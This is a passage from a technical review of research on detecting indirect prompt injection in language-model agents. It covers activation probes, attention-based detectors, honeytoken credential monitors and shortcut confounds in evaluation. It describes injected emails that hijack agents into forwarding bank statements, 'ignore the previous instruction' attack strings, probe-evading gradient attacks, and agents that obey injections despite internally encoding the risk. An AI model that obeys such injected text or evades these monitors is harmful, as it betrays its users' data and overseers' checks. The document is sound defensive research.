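The best layer lies near the start of Qwen3.5-9B and just before the end of Kimi-K3, so no rule such as "use the middle layer" fits all eight models. The range of good layers is also wider in some models than in others. Dong and colleagues suggest choosing the layer using a small labelled set kept apart from the final test. Longer training can also lower performance. On Kimi-K3, the strict score fell from 0.974 after one pass through the training data to 0.953 after ten.

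The researchers then read activations at other positions in the text on two models, training separate probes for each position. The table gives the best layer's score on the strict test.

| Where they read the activation | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Four positions around the marker that opens the reply | 0.973–0.980 | 0.925–0.944 |
| After the model's reasoning | 0.935 | 0.837 |
| After the tool call | 0.794 | 0.712 |

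The signal is strongest just before the reply and much weaker once the model has written the call. Probes at the last position still fitted their training data fairly well, with best scores of 0.894 and 0.956, but they did not generalise, possibly because the activation by then largely reflects the call itself, and banking and Slack agents call different tools. An early reading also leaves time to intervene. Dong and colleagues use this in a defence that adds a warning to the agent's reasoning when the score is high.

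On Qwen3.5-9B, probes trained at one of the four neighbouring token positions around the marker often did worse at the others. A team that changes its chat format may therefore have to retrain its probe.

### Small training sets, another language and other benchmarks

With 256 training examples, few enough to label by hand, the Qwen3-8B probe reached 0.909 on the strict test. With small training sets, the training score rose quickly while the held-out score lagged, and the gap narrowed as the set grew. Dong and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the probe relied less on quirks of its training data, though a quirk shared by the training and test data would not show up in the gap.

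To test transfer between languages, the researchers translated AgentDojo's user-facing text and tool content into Chinese and ran Qwen3-8B on both versions. A probe trained on English runs scored 0.975 in English and 0.940 in Chinese. One trained on Chinese runs scored 0.976 in Chinese and 0.953 in English. One trained on both scored 0.972 in English and 0.981 in Chinese. They again chose the layers by test score. Transfer from Chinese to English was better than the reverse at 31 of the 36 layers, and they don't explain why. Part of the loss in either direction may be unrelated to language, because the agent sometimes took a different path in the translated task. The two versions had different labels at 2,797 of the 23,654 matched detection points. Like TaskTracker's translations, the experiment didn't test languages with little training data.

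The Qwen3-8B probe also worked on other agent benchmarks without retraining. It scored 0.965 on a mix of 4,285 detection points from InjecAgent and 10,862 from AgentDyn, but this combined score doesn't show how often the probe flagged AgentDyn's legitimate third-party instructions.

Results outside agent benchmarks are weaker. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, by Gupta and Tembey (2026) of the security company Operant AI, compared five detectors that use a model's internal signals, including an adapted version of the exposure probe. Each test case was a single prompt with a task and a piece of external content, and the 1,000 harmless cases had the same layout as the 2,000 attacks. The adapted probe scored 0.836 on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the best of the five, and 0.683 on Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the worst. PIShield, the single-reading detector from Zou and colleagues, scored 0.793 and 0.935 on those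 models.

Gupta and Tembey say their test does not strictly reproduce the original methods. The models are different, and the content doesn't arrive through a tool call. Many of the attacks ask for a hidden prompt or forbidden advice, whereas AgentDojo's mostly ask for an action. They also replaced some failed attacks with rewritten versions that succeeded. Any of these differences could have lowered the scores. Still, a team can't assume that a probe that transfers between agent benchmarks will work on a different prompt layout or model.

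### Reading a closed model's run with an open model

A company that uses a closed model over the internet can't record the model's activations, but it has the text of the run because its software executes the tool calls and sends the outputs back. Dong and colleagues tested whether that text is enough to detect exposure. They took strict-test moments from other models' runs, converted the text to Qwen3-8B's format and passed it through Qwen3-8B. Without retraining, the Qwen3-8B probe detected exposure about as well as the probes trained on the models that had produced the runs.

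For the invoice agent, the company would send the conversation so far to a small model on its own hardware each time a tool output arrives. The small model would process the text without writing a reply, and the probe would score its activation before the closed model received the third email. This requires an extra pass through a second model. Dong and colleagues present monitoring closed models this way as a possibility, since their experiment used only runs from open models. Runs from closed models should be similar because the injection is in the tool output in both cases. Developers of closed models can probe their own models directly, and Anthropic already does so on tool outputs in many of its products, according to Kale and Vishwanath.

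The result weakens one argument for reading activations, because Qwen3-8B received only the text of another model's run. If its probe does as well as the agent's own, the text already contains what is needed to detect exposure, and the activations are a good way of processing it. Qwen3-8B has advantages over a typical text filter because it processes the user's request and the whole history along with the suspicious email, and it can use what it learned from a vast amount of other text. A text filter of similar size with the same input might do equally well. A second model is much less likely to help predict whether the agent will obey the injected instructions, because that depends on the agent.

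Experiments on base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, also suggest that exposure is mainly a property of the text. Probes on the base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B reached 0.964 and 0.945 on the strict test, again at the best layer. The detector from Wen and colleagues did much worse with a base model, but it also uses gradients and was scored by accuracy at a threshold, so the two results may be compatible.

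### What the probe's score corresponds to

A high AUROC doesn't show which property of the text or conversation the probe detects. To narrow this down, Dong and colleagues wrote 128 statements that might describe that property, 96 about injections and 32 controls about unrelated matters such as scheduling.

At each detection point, they insert a short note at the start of the model's reasoning. It offers a statement as option A and its negation as option B, and ends where the model has to name one. They record the probability of each letter as the next token, then repeat the question with the options swapped, in case the model favours a letter. For statement $c$ at detection point $x$, the model's agreement is

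$$s_c(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(P_{\text{base}}(A) + P_{\text{swap}}(B)\right).$$

A good explanation should follow the probe's score and also predict exposure by itself. The researchers measure the first with $\alpha_c$, the absolute rank correlation between agreement and probe score. For the second, they take the AUROC of agreement as a detector, $G_c$, and rescale it so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1:

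$$\gamma_c = \max(0,\ 2(G_c - 0.5)), \qquad B_c = \sqrt{\alpha_c\,\gamma_c}$$

On Qwen3-8B, the statement that a tool output contains a directive about how to respond has a correlation of 0.421 and an AUROC of 0.947. These values give a $\gamma_c$ of 0.894 and an explanation score $B_c$ of 0.61, the highest for this model. The table shows a shortened version of each model's top statement and the rank of the plainest candidate, that a risk of prompt injection is present.

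| Model | Top statement | Score | Rank of "injection risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | Untrusted content addresses the assistant | 0.433 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | A tool output contains a directive on how to respond | 0.613 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | The input tries to extract the prompt or instructions | 0.591 | 19 |
| gpt-oss-20b | A tool output seems to contain malicious instructions | 0.482 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | A tool output contains a directive on how to respond | 0.558 | 28 |
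| Gemma-4-31B | Injected instructions may be influencing the planned response | 0.668 | 87 |
| GLM-5.2 | Injected instructions may be influencing the planned response | 0.686 | 8 |
| Kimi-K3 | The model may be about to follow embedded instructions instead of the user's task | 0.706 | 4 |

The plain statement never ranks first. Dong and colleagues conclude that the probes capture more than a general sense of injection risk, and that the same detection can rely on different cues in different models. A probe only has to separate exposed from unexposed moments, and several properties of an injection would make that possible. Which property works best can depend on the model's training and on the layer. The probe for Qwen3.5-9B reads layer 2 of 32, where the model has probably done little to plan a response.

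Some of these differences are smaller than the ranks suggest. On Kimi-K3, the statement about a directive in a tool output ranks second with 0.689, barely behind the top statement. On Qwen3.5-9B, it ranks 65th with 0.229, which is a more convincing difference.

Some control statements also scored higher than they should have. On Gemma-4-31B, the statement that the user wants a translation or language editing scored 0.564, above the 0.464 for injection risk. On Qwen3.5-2B, the statement that the conversation contains specific numbers ranked third. The smallest model also gave more probability to tokens other than A and B, and its best statement detected exposure with an AUROC of only 0.753, although its probe reached 0.979. The researchers consider its profile less reliable and stress that the scores show associations, not causes. Asking the question may prompt the model to consider something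 that played no part in the original run.

For Gemma-4-31B, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3, the top statements concern the model's own next response. Attacks on these three succeeded in an average of 1.6% of the runs in which an injection surfaced, compared with 13.6% for the other five. Dong and colleagues suggest that a model may resist better when its exposure signal is tied to planning the next action. But these are also the three largest models, so size or better training could explain both their top statements and their low attack success rates. Qwen3.5-2B fits the pattern poorly because its top statement concerns whom the text addresses, yet its attack success rate was only 3.0%, close to Gemma's 2.8%. It completed only 55% of the users' tasks in those runs, so many attacks may have failed because the model couldn't carry them out.

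## Telling an obeyed injection from a resisted one

TaskTracker and the probes from Dong and colleagues detect exposure, so their alarms don't show whether the agent will obey the injection.

Suppose an agent reads 1,000 tool outputs that contain injections and would obey 20% of them, a rate within the range Kale and Vishwanath measured. A detector catches 95% of the injections the agent would obey and 95% of those it would resist.

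| | Agent would obey | Agent would resist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected outputs | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Alarms | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Missed | 10 | 40 | 50 |

Four in five alarms are for injections that would have failed anyway. That share grows as models get better at resisting injections. If the agent obeyed 2% of injections, only 19 of the 950 alarms would be for actual hijacks.

The other 760 alerts are worth raising if the software only records them for a security team. Each one shows that someone has planted an attack, and the team can remove the text before a weaker agent reads it. A resisted injection may also succeed on a later reading, because a model's output is usually partly random.

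If an alarm ends the task, the same 760 alarms stop tasks that the agent would have completed correctly. Anyone who can email the agent could then stop it with an obvious injection that it would never obey. A team can avoid this by predicting whether the agent will obey, or by choosing a low-overhead response that it can apply to all 950 alarms.

### Agents that encode an injection and still obey it

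In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong and colleagues describe a knowledge–action gap, in which a model's activations encode its exposure to an injection but the model follows the injection anyway. The clearest evidence comes from successful attacks. The researchers had a language model repeatedly rewrite injected tool outputs and kept the versions that hijacked the agent. Their existing probes detected exposure to these attacks with an AUROC of 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B.

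Since base models already encode exposure, Dong and colleagues suggest that later training does not reliably connect this signal to what the agent does.

The models they tested write out their reasoning before acting, which provides more evidence about the gap. In 634 exposed moments that the probe had detected, the researchers found two main kinds of failure: the reasoning never mentioned the risk, or it mentioned the risk and the agent followed the injection anyway. When the reasoning contained an effective defence, the attack failed 92.9% of the time. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) searched the reasoning of hijacked agents for words of suspicion or refusal. They found such words in only 4–9% of hijacked runs across nine open models, although a keyword search misses doubts phrased in other ways.

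"Knowledge" may be too strong a word for this, because a successful probe doesn't show that the model itself uses the information in its activations, or could use it without help.

### A reminder that only the probe can trigger

Dong and colleagues propose intervening in the model's reasoning when the probe's score before a reply exceeds 0.5. The software starts the reasoning with a short passage about guarding against injected instructions, and the model continues from there. The intervention stays active for the next three replies in case the injection takes effect later.

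The evaluation covered six models on the eight hardest AgentDojo settings from banking and travel, with 3,408 attack runs per model and defence. It also included 291 ordinary tasks without injections. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then the share of ordinary tasks completed, both in per cent.

| Model | No defence | Reminder in every tool output | Added reasoning at every reply | Added reasoning when the probe fires |
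|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 / 65.6 | 18.2 / 68.0 | 3.6 / 54.3 | 2.9 / 69.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7 / 50.7 | 8.5 / 47.9 | 2.3 / 29.2 | 3.2 / 50.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2 / 93.8 | 7.6 / 90.7 | 2.7 / 82.6 | 3.0 / 88.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6 / 92.4 | 0.1 / 89.0 | 0.0 / 82.4 | 0.0 / 89.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44.0 / 70.6 | 15.0 / 66.3 | 7.0 / 56.0 | 7.0 / 66.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9 / 91.4 | 0.0 / 93.5 | 0.0 / 91.1 | 0.0 / 91.8 |

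The added reasoning stops most attacks with or without the probe. The probe helps by keeping that reasoning out of ordinary tasks, where it can greatly reduce the completion rate. Adding it to every reply cut the share of tasks Qwen3.5-2B completed from 50.7% to 29.2%. With the probe, the largest loss on any model was 5.6 points, on Qwen3.5-9B. With 291 runs, differences of two or three points could easily be chance.

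A plain reminder in every tool output, which needs no probe, did about as well as probe-triggered reasoning on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B. But on Qwen3-8B, attacks succeeded 18.2% of the time with the reminder and 2.9% with the probe-triggered reasoning.

This defence makes resisted injections much less of a problem, because a false prediction of harm adds a short passage of reasoning instead of ending the task. However, the ordinary tasks contained no injections, so the completion figures don't measure how often an agent finishes the user's task after a correct prediction of harm. The probes also read the layers that had scored best on held-out banking and travel runs, and the researchers tested the defence in those same applications. The researchers acknowledge that none of the attacks was optimised against the probe or the added reasoning.

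### What attention shows about the instruction a model follows

Several methods use attention weights instead of the activations themselves. Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, which work in parallel. For each token $i$, a head assigns a weight to that token and every earlier one:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

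Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors of length $d$ that the head computes from tokens $i$ and $j$. The weights for token $i$ add up to 1, and the head mixes information from the tokens in those proportions. *AttnTrace* (2025), which uses attention to trace a model's output back to its sources, describes the weight as how much one token would influence the representation of another. A large weight is weak evidence by itself, because some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a lot of attention without mattering to the answer.

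*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) reports that in some heads, attention to the developer's instruction drops when the data contains an injection. Its detector takes an instruction and a piece of data, sums the attention from the last token to the instruction in each selected head, and averages these sums across the heads to get a focus score. It flags an injection when the score is below a threshold.

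To choose the heads, the researchers had GPT-4 generate 30 random sentences and made attacked copies by appending a simple command to ignore the previous instruction. They kept a head if

$$\mu_N - 4\sigma_N > \mu_A + 4\sigma_A,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its attention to the instruction, on normal ($N$) and attacked ($A$) text. A head with means of 0.60 and 0.20 and standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.05 would just pass, at 0.44 against 0.40. The method needs no other training data. On two public datasets and five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, it improved AUROC by up to 10% over earlier detectors.

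Hung and colleagues also found that attack types with higher success rates drew more attention away from the instruction. This links attention to obedience across attack types, but the detector doesn't predict whether an individual attack will succeed. Their tests were single-step. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) applies the method in a realistic agent setting, checks whether its threshold carries over, and replaces the threshold with a trained classifier.

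### Refusing only the injections that would work

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, use attention to predict whether the model will obey. Their method needs a prompt in which the software knows which tokens are the developer's instruction and which are data. For every head, it computes the instruction's share of the last token's attention to both:

$$\rho = \frac{S_{\text{ins}}}{S_{\text{ins}} + S_{\text{data}}}$$

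If a head gives 0.3 of its attention to the instruction, 0.1 to the data and the rest to formatting tokens, $\rho$ is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. Two logistic regressions take the ratios from all heads as input. One, the existence probe, learns to separate clean inputs from attacked ones. The other, the breach probe, trains only on attacked inputs, labeled by whether the model followed the injection when the researchers let it answer. Before the model writes anything, the software checks both scores and refuses the input only if both exceed their thresholds.

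The experiments cover six open models and four single-step tasks: sentiment classification, translation, summarisation and reading comprehension. Both the existence probe and Attention Tracker detected injections with an average AUROC of 1.000 on every model. But the existence score's AUROC for predicting which injections would succeed was only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the breach probe. This is good evidence that exposure to an injection and obedience to it leave different traces, at least in these tasks. The existence probe for Qwen3-8B used about 10 heads per task, while the breach probe typically used 100–300.

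The next table shows sentiment classification on Qwen3-8B with six versions of the developer's prompt and 500 attacked inputs for each.

| Prompt | Injections resisted | Resisted injections refused | Attacks that got through, out of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 322 | 12.4% | 1.6% |
| Separate roles | 235 | 8.9% | 3.8% |
| Delimiters around the data | 457 | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Fixed output format | 450 | 6.2% | 1.2% |
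| Task repeated after the data | 500 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Explicit safety rule | 500 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Attention Tracker refused every resisted injection with all six prompts. BASIS refused far fewer, but the last two rows barely test its predictions, because no attack succeeded and a system that refused nothing would have done as well. BASIS also did less well in the third row than it appears. Only 43 injections succeeded against that prompt without a defence, and BASIS let about nine of them through.

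Over all tasks and models, the method caught 93.2% of obeyed injections and refused 18.4% of resisted ones. It did worst on translation, where it refused 30.7% of resisted injections. At the overall rates, the 1,000 injected outputs from the start of this section would produce about 333 alarms instead of 950: 186 for injections the agent would obey and 147 for ones it would resist. A single probe trained on clean and attacked inputs together, with obedience as the label, did almost as well (0.949), so most of the benefit comes from labelling examples by outcome rather than from using two probes.

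Qin and colleagues also average the breach probe's predictions to compare prompts before deployment. Across 144 combinations of model, task and prompt, the resulting robustness score had a rank correlation of −0.99 with the actual attack success rate.

An attacker with access to the probes' scores can weaken the method. The researchers used gradients to search for text that would hijack Qwen3-8B while keeping the breach score low. BASIS then caught 73% of successful injections, down from 94%, and 12 of 50 attacks got through. When the same search targeted the existence probe, BASIS still blocked every attack.

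BASIS passes an injection to the model if it predicts that the model will resist it. In an agent, the injection then stays in the history and the agent could obey it at a later step, so BASIS would have to repeat the prediction before every reply. These experiments don't test how well that would work, because each of the four tasks ends after one answer.

### A hijack detector that may detect exposure

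Zhu and colleagues ran nine open models as agents in AgentDojo's banking application. They tested each model on every combination of 16 user tasks, nine attacker goals and four types of attack, for 576 cases per model. They then trained logistic regressions on activations to separate hijacked runs from runs that followed the user's task. The detector reads one activation and returns a probability of hijack. They compared reading it at what they call the tool-input position, where the injected content enters the agent's context, with reading it where the agent commits to a tool call.

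With 80% of the runs used for training and 20% for testing, the AUROC at the tool-input position ranged from 0.878 to 1.000. On Qwen3-14B, it was 0.993 at that position and 0.846 at the call. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the reading at the tool input caught 97% of hijacks, while the reading at the call caught 53%. A simpler method, which measured how closely an activation pointed in the average direction of hijacked runs, did worse on seven of the nine models.

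These results probably reflect whether a model was exposed to an injection more than whether it obeyed one. Three of the models obeyed all 576 attacks, so their harmless examples must have come from runs without an attack. A probe could perfectly separate those examples from the obeyed attacks just by detecting the injection. Dong and colleagues make a similar criticism of this design.

The hijack rates, from 82% to 100%, may also be too high. The measure counts a hijack when the injection causes the agent to call the tool the attacker wanted. On Qwen3-4B, every hijacked agent made that call in its next step, yet only 9% took a different next action than in a clean run. Most hostile calls therefore seem to have used a tool that the user's task needed anyway. If the software compared only tool names, some of the calls it counted as hijacks could have been legitimate payments.

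### Finding the text behind a tool call

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Guides the Agent?*, wait until the agent has written a tool call and then look for the text that led to it. Their system, AttnLocate, takes the agent's context, the new call and the attention weights between them. It works in four steps:

1. It averages the weights over the heads in each layer, then over the layers, giving most weight to those about two-thirds of the way through the model.
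2. For each token of outside text, it summarises the attention from the tokens of the call, including the mean, the maximum and the spread.
3. A small neural network, adapted from object detection in images, uses these summaries to decide whether any passage guided the call, and marks where the passage starts and ends.
4. The software looks up who supplied the passage and flags the call if that source lacks the authority to direct it.

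For the invoice agent, the output would be the sentence about forwarding the bank statement, its source (the third email) and a verdict on the call. The agent would already have decided to send the statement, but the software could still block the call.

The evaluation of AttnLocate covered ten agent configurations on MCPTox, a benchmark that hides instructions in tool descriptions, and six on InjecAgent, which puts them in tool outputs. The localisation score is the overlap between the predicted and true passages divided by their combined extent. If both are 20 tokens long and the prediction starts three tokens late, they share 17 of 23 tokens, a score of 0.74. The average over all tests was 0.743. AttnLocate detected 93.4% of hijacks with a false-alarm rate of 6.7%. On InjecAgent, it detected 95–98% of hijacks with false-alarm rates of 3–9%.

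Each of these results comes from a detector trained for that model and benchmark. A detector trained on Qwen3-8B had AUROCs of 0.859 to 0.921 on five other configurations, compared with 0.988 on its own. The system also caught fewer hijacks in longer contexts, with detection falling from 97% in contexts of up to 256 tokens to 86% in those above 2,048. An agent that reads a few web pages will have a context far longer than 2,048 tokens. Without special training to discount attention sinks, the false-alarm rate was 41.7%.

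Gao and colleagues define a positive case as a successful attack, so AttnLocate is meant to detect injections that the agent obeys. They report a single false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how often AttnLocate flags a harmless call made after the agent has resisted an injection.

The authority check is relevant to the accountant's email, where the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a message. A team can give tool outputs authority without retraining the detector. Under three such policies, AttnLocate caught 91–95% of unauthorised calls. But a rule that gives authority to the whole mailbox would also give it to the attacker's email, so the software would need to record who sent each message and have evidence that the sender is genuine.

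### Stolen credentials

When an injection steals a password or access key, a monitor has something more definite to look for, because the secret has to leave the system. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) describes a prototype for agents whose context contains both credentials and untrusted text. The prototype combines a probe, planted false credentials and a running total of leaked information.

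The probe reads activations in the last quarter of the layers, at the end of the prompt. It doesn't read them at the credentials themselves, which may come before the attacker's text and so can't reflect it. From 500 benign prompts, the researchers estimate the normal mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$ of each number $z_j$ in a layer's activation. They then compute how far a new activation lies from normal:

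$$D = \sqrt{\sum_j \frac{(z_j - \mu_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2 + \lambda}}$$

The small constant $\lambda$ prevents division by values near zero. A small neural network combines the distances from the layers into one score. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.998 and a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, while four detectors that read the model's output scored between 0.73 and 0.90. The probe also remained accurate when attackers asked for the secret in an encoded form, such as Base64, which defeats a search for the original string. However, the experiment separates benign prompts from credential-seeking ones, so a high score shows that the prompt seeks a credential, but the model might still have refused to give it.

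The false credentials, or honeytokens, provide evidence of an actual leak. The software generates realistic fakes from the character patterns of real credentials and puts them in the agent's context, while the real ones stay in a separate store that the tools use. If a fake appears in the output, the agent has revealed something it shouldn't have. With $k$ fakes, $m$ visible real credentials and a text detector that misses a leaked fake with probability $\beta$, an attacker who picks one at random triggers an alarm with probability

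$$\frac{k}{m+k}(1-\beta).$$

With four fake credentials, one real one and a 1% miss rate, the chance of detection is 79%. It can fall to zero if the context shows which credential works. In the combined single-turn tests, honeytokens alone caught only 30% of attacks but raised no false alarms.

The running total targets an attacker who extracts a secret a little at a time. After each answer, a trained network scores how well the answer fits the real secret compared with 16 decoys. If $p$ is the share of the score that goes to the real secret, the estimated leak in bits is

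$$\hat{I} = \log_2 17 + \log_2 p.$$

An answer that gives no clue has $p = 1/17$ and adds nothing, while one with $p = 1/2$ adds 3.09 bits. Three answers with $p = 1/2$ bring the total to 9.26 bits, which is past the 9 bits at which the software starts removing suspicious text. A fourth exceeds the 10-bit budget, so the software blocks it. A single answer can add at most 4.09 bits, so this monitor can't catch a whole password leaked in one answer.

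Chauhan and Revankar tested the running total on 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight attempted small leaks. It detected 90% of the attacks, on average at turn nine, and blocked no harmless conversations. LlamaGuard, a commercial-style safety classifier that evaluated each turn separately, detected 12%. Most of the attacks that the running total missed leaked early and ended before the total reached the threshold.

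In the separate single-turn tests, all the monitors together detected 94% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1.8%. The probe alone detected 88%, and the version without access to activations detected 71%.

The researchers call these results preliminary. They wrote the multi-turn conversations themselves, haven't tested whether a probe transfers between models, and warn that an AUROC as high as 0.998 needs independent replication. An attacker may have learned more than the leak estimate indicates, and can reset the estimate by starting a new conversation. For agents, the most serious limit is that the prototype doesn't check the arguments of tool calls, since the invoice agent would send the bank statement as an argument to the email tool.

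## Whether probes detect the injection or something that accompanies it

A probe can reach an AUROC of 0.998 either because it detects injections almost perfectly or because the attacked and clean examples differ in some other way that is easy to detect.

A probe can score well in training by using any difference between the examples labelled as attacks and the rest. Suppose every injection in a set of recorded runs adds a paragraph to an email, so emails with injections average 600 words and clean ones average 400. A rule that flags every email over 500 words will score well, even though it ignores what the emails say. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut.

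The usual safeguard is to test a probe on data kept out of training. This exposes a rule that depends on an accident of the training examples, such as one sender's name. It can't expose the length rule if the held-out runs come from the same simulator, because injections lengthen those emails too. Only examples that break the link between length and injection, such as a long invoice with no injection, would show that the rule measures length. Kale and Vishwanath cite an earlier probe for deception that flagged conversations about deception even when the model's answers were honest.

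### A banner of gibberish

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, looked for shortcuts in a probe on an agent that works from screenshots. They replayed 80 recorded web tasks through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that processes images and text. In each task they planted one injection, either in a banner on the screenshot, in the accessibility tree (a text description of the page's elements) or in a tool output. They trained a separate probe for each location on 48 tasks and tested the probes on 20 others, which gave 20 attacked steps and about 200 clean ones.

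The researchers also trained a logistic regression without activations, using only the step number, the number of steps in the task, the length of the prompt, and the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version.

| Place of the injection | Probe's AUROC | 95% interval | AUROC from the four values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banner on the screenshot | 0.998 | 0.991–1.000 | 0.614 |
| Accessibility tree | 0.705 | 0.600–0.818 | 1.000 |
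| Tool output | 0.771 | 0.630–0.902 | 1.000 |

The perfect scores are partly a result of the test's design. The difference in length is zero for every clean step and positive for every text injection, so it is enough to separate them. A deployed monitor could not calculate this difference, because a real email comes without a clean version for comparison. More seriously, the two text probes usually scored harmless text higher than attacks when Li and colleagues inserted harmless text of roughly the same length. The AUROC was 0.355 for the accessibility tree and 0.362 for tool outputs.

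A banner adds almost nothing to the prompt's length, so the four values can't explain the probe's AUROC of 0.998 on real attacks. The researchers therefore replaced the attacker's words and kept the banner's position, size, font and colour. Without retraining, the probe separated gibberish banners from clean screenshots with the same AUROC of 0.998. Banners with an ordinary interface instruction scored 0.993, and blank rectangles scored 0.691. When the probe had to separate attacks from gibberish, its AUROC was 0.489, about the same as guessing.

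The probe mostly detects whether a banner with writing is present. It may also respond somewhat to what the writing says, since the attack scored higher than the harmless instruction in 18 of 20 pairs. But the researchers used only five harmless instructions, and the gibberish kept the attack's punctuation and mix of capitals, so the probe could be responding to how attack text looks. They also ran this test on only one model, and with 20 test tasks, the interval for the direct comparison with gibberish is 0.327 to 0.647.

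### Passing the standard test without the model

Kale and Vishwanath looked for the same problem in text agents, using about 23,000 AgentDojo runs for each of six open models. They trained probes with the recipe from Dong and colleagues, who read one activation just before each reply. The negative examples are activations read at the other such points in attacked runs. For the invoice agent, the probe has to distinguish the moment after the third email from the moments after the user's request, the search results and the first two emails.

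The moments being compared differ in more than the injection. For example, the agent can't have read an injection before the first tool output. Kale and Vishwanath fitted a logistic regression to seven numbers. Four describe the position in the conversation: the step number, the number of messages, the number of tool outputs, and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three are the lengths of the prompt, the latest tool output, and all tool outputs combined.

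These seven numbers gave an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in the applications that supplied the training data and 0.91 to 0.96 in new applications. The probes scored 0.97 to 1.00 across both settings. The four position numbers alone reached 0.80 to 0.86. The numbers work this well largely because AgentDojo's injections arrive at predictable moments and usually add text, which may not be true of real attacks.

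A better test keeps the moment fixed and changes only the text. Kale and Vishwanath built five versions of each test moment. For the invoice agent, the versions would look like this.

| Version | Text below the invoice in the third email | Should the probe flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | A formatted block, signed with the user's name, that asks the agent to forward the bank statement | Yes |
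| Plain-text attack | The same request without the block | Yes |
| Clean twin | Nothing | No |
| Harmless look-alike | The same block around a notice that a meeting has moved | No |
| Harmless instruction | A request for a human reader to bring a laptop to a workshop | No |

The clean twin comes from a run of the same task without an attack. In a check on four models, the prompts in 85–89% of pairs were identical token for token apart from the injected text. The seven conversation numbers do much worse here, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.75 against clean twins and 0.59 to 0.65 against look-alikes.

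In familiar applications, the probes' median AUROC across the six models also fell, from 0.99 on the standard test to 0.87 against clean twins. Position can't separate an attack from its twin, so the probes do detect part of the injection. But a probe can rank most attacks above their twins and still score both above 0.5, the default threshold. At that threshold, the probes flagged a median of 80% of clean twins, 98% of look-alikes and 90% of harmless instructions.

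Alarms on clean twins are stronger evidence of a fault than alarms on look-alikes, because only the look-alikes contain something a security team might want to be alerted to. A look-alike has a message in a tool output, written as if it came from the user. Under Kale and Vishwanath's definition this isn't an injection, because the message doesn't direct the agent to do anything.

### Adding the missing examples to the training data

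If the training data lets a probe use position and formatting, the remedy is to add harmless examples with the same position and formatting. Kale and Vishwanath call these matched negatives. For each formatted attack in the training runs, they added its clean counterpart and a harmless look-alike. They also added examples from the other points in clean runs. They included the attacker's request as plain text, labelled as an attack, so that formatting alone would not predict the label. In familiar applications, this added roughly 1,500 to 2,000 negatives to the existing 12,000 to 19,000.

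The table compares the standard probe with the new one. All values are medians over the six models. The last row uses a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary tool outputs in the training applications, and the other percentages use the default threshold of 0.5.

| | Familiar applications: standard | Familiar: matched negatives | New applications: standard | New: matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
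| AUROC, attack against clean twin | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions flagged | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attacks flagged | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| Successful attacks flagged | 79% | 95% | 80% | 82% |

The new probe also uses a different training procedure, a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Trained this way on the old data, a probe caught 91% of successful attacks in familiar applications, so most of the rise from 79% to 95% comes from the procedure. The fall in false alarms comes mainly from the new data, since this version still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes.

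Kale and Vishwanath then added clean twins and look-alikes separately, keeping the procedure and layer fixed. Adding only clean twins cut the share of twins flagged from 57% to 22%, but the probe still flagged 89% of look-alikes. Adding only look-alikes cut the share of look-alikes flagged from 96% to 12%, but the probe still flagged 37% of twins. With both added, it flagged 16% of twins and 9% of look-alikes. Adding the same number of clean moments from other positions in the conversation reduced the share of twins flagged only to 45%. A team therefore needs harmless examples from the same moments as its attacks, which it can get by running the same tasks without injections.

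The repair for formatting is less complete. The added look-alikes used only one of the six attack formats. When the researchers put harmless notices into two of the other formats, the new probe flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, down from 92% with the old training data. The probe had still partly learned to treat those formats as attacks. AgentDojo also reuses one attacker account per application, such as a single bank account number, so the probe may detect some attacks in familiar applications by recognising that account.

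### Weaker results in new applications

For the tests in new applications, Kale and Vishwanath trained on two of AgentDojo's four applications and tested on the other two. False alarms stayed low, but detection varied widely, which the medians don't show. The next table gives the share of attacks caught when the threshold flags 5% of clean twins.

| Model | Standard probe | With matched negatives |
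|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 78% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23% | 31% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 59% | 54% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 62% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 91% | 91% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 30% | 82% |

Training on three applications instead of two made little difference. The new probe also gives lower scores overall in applications it has no data from, so it flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold.

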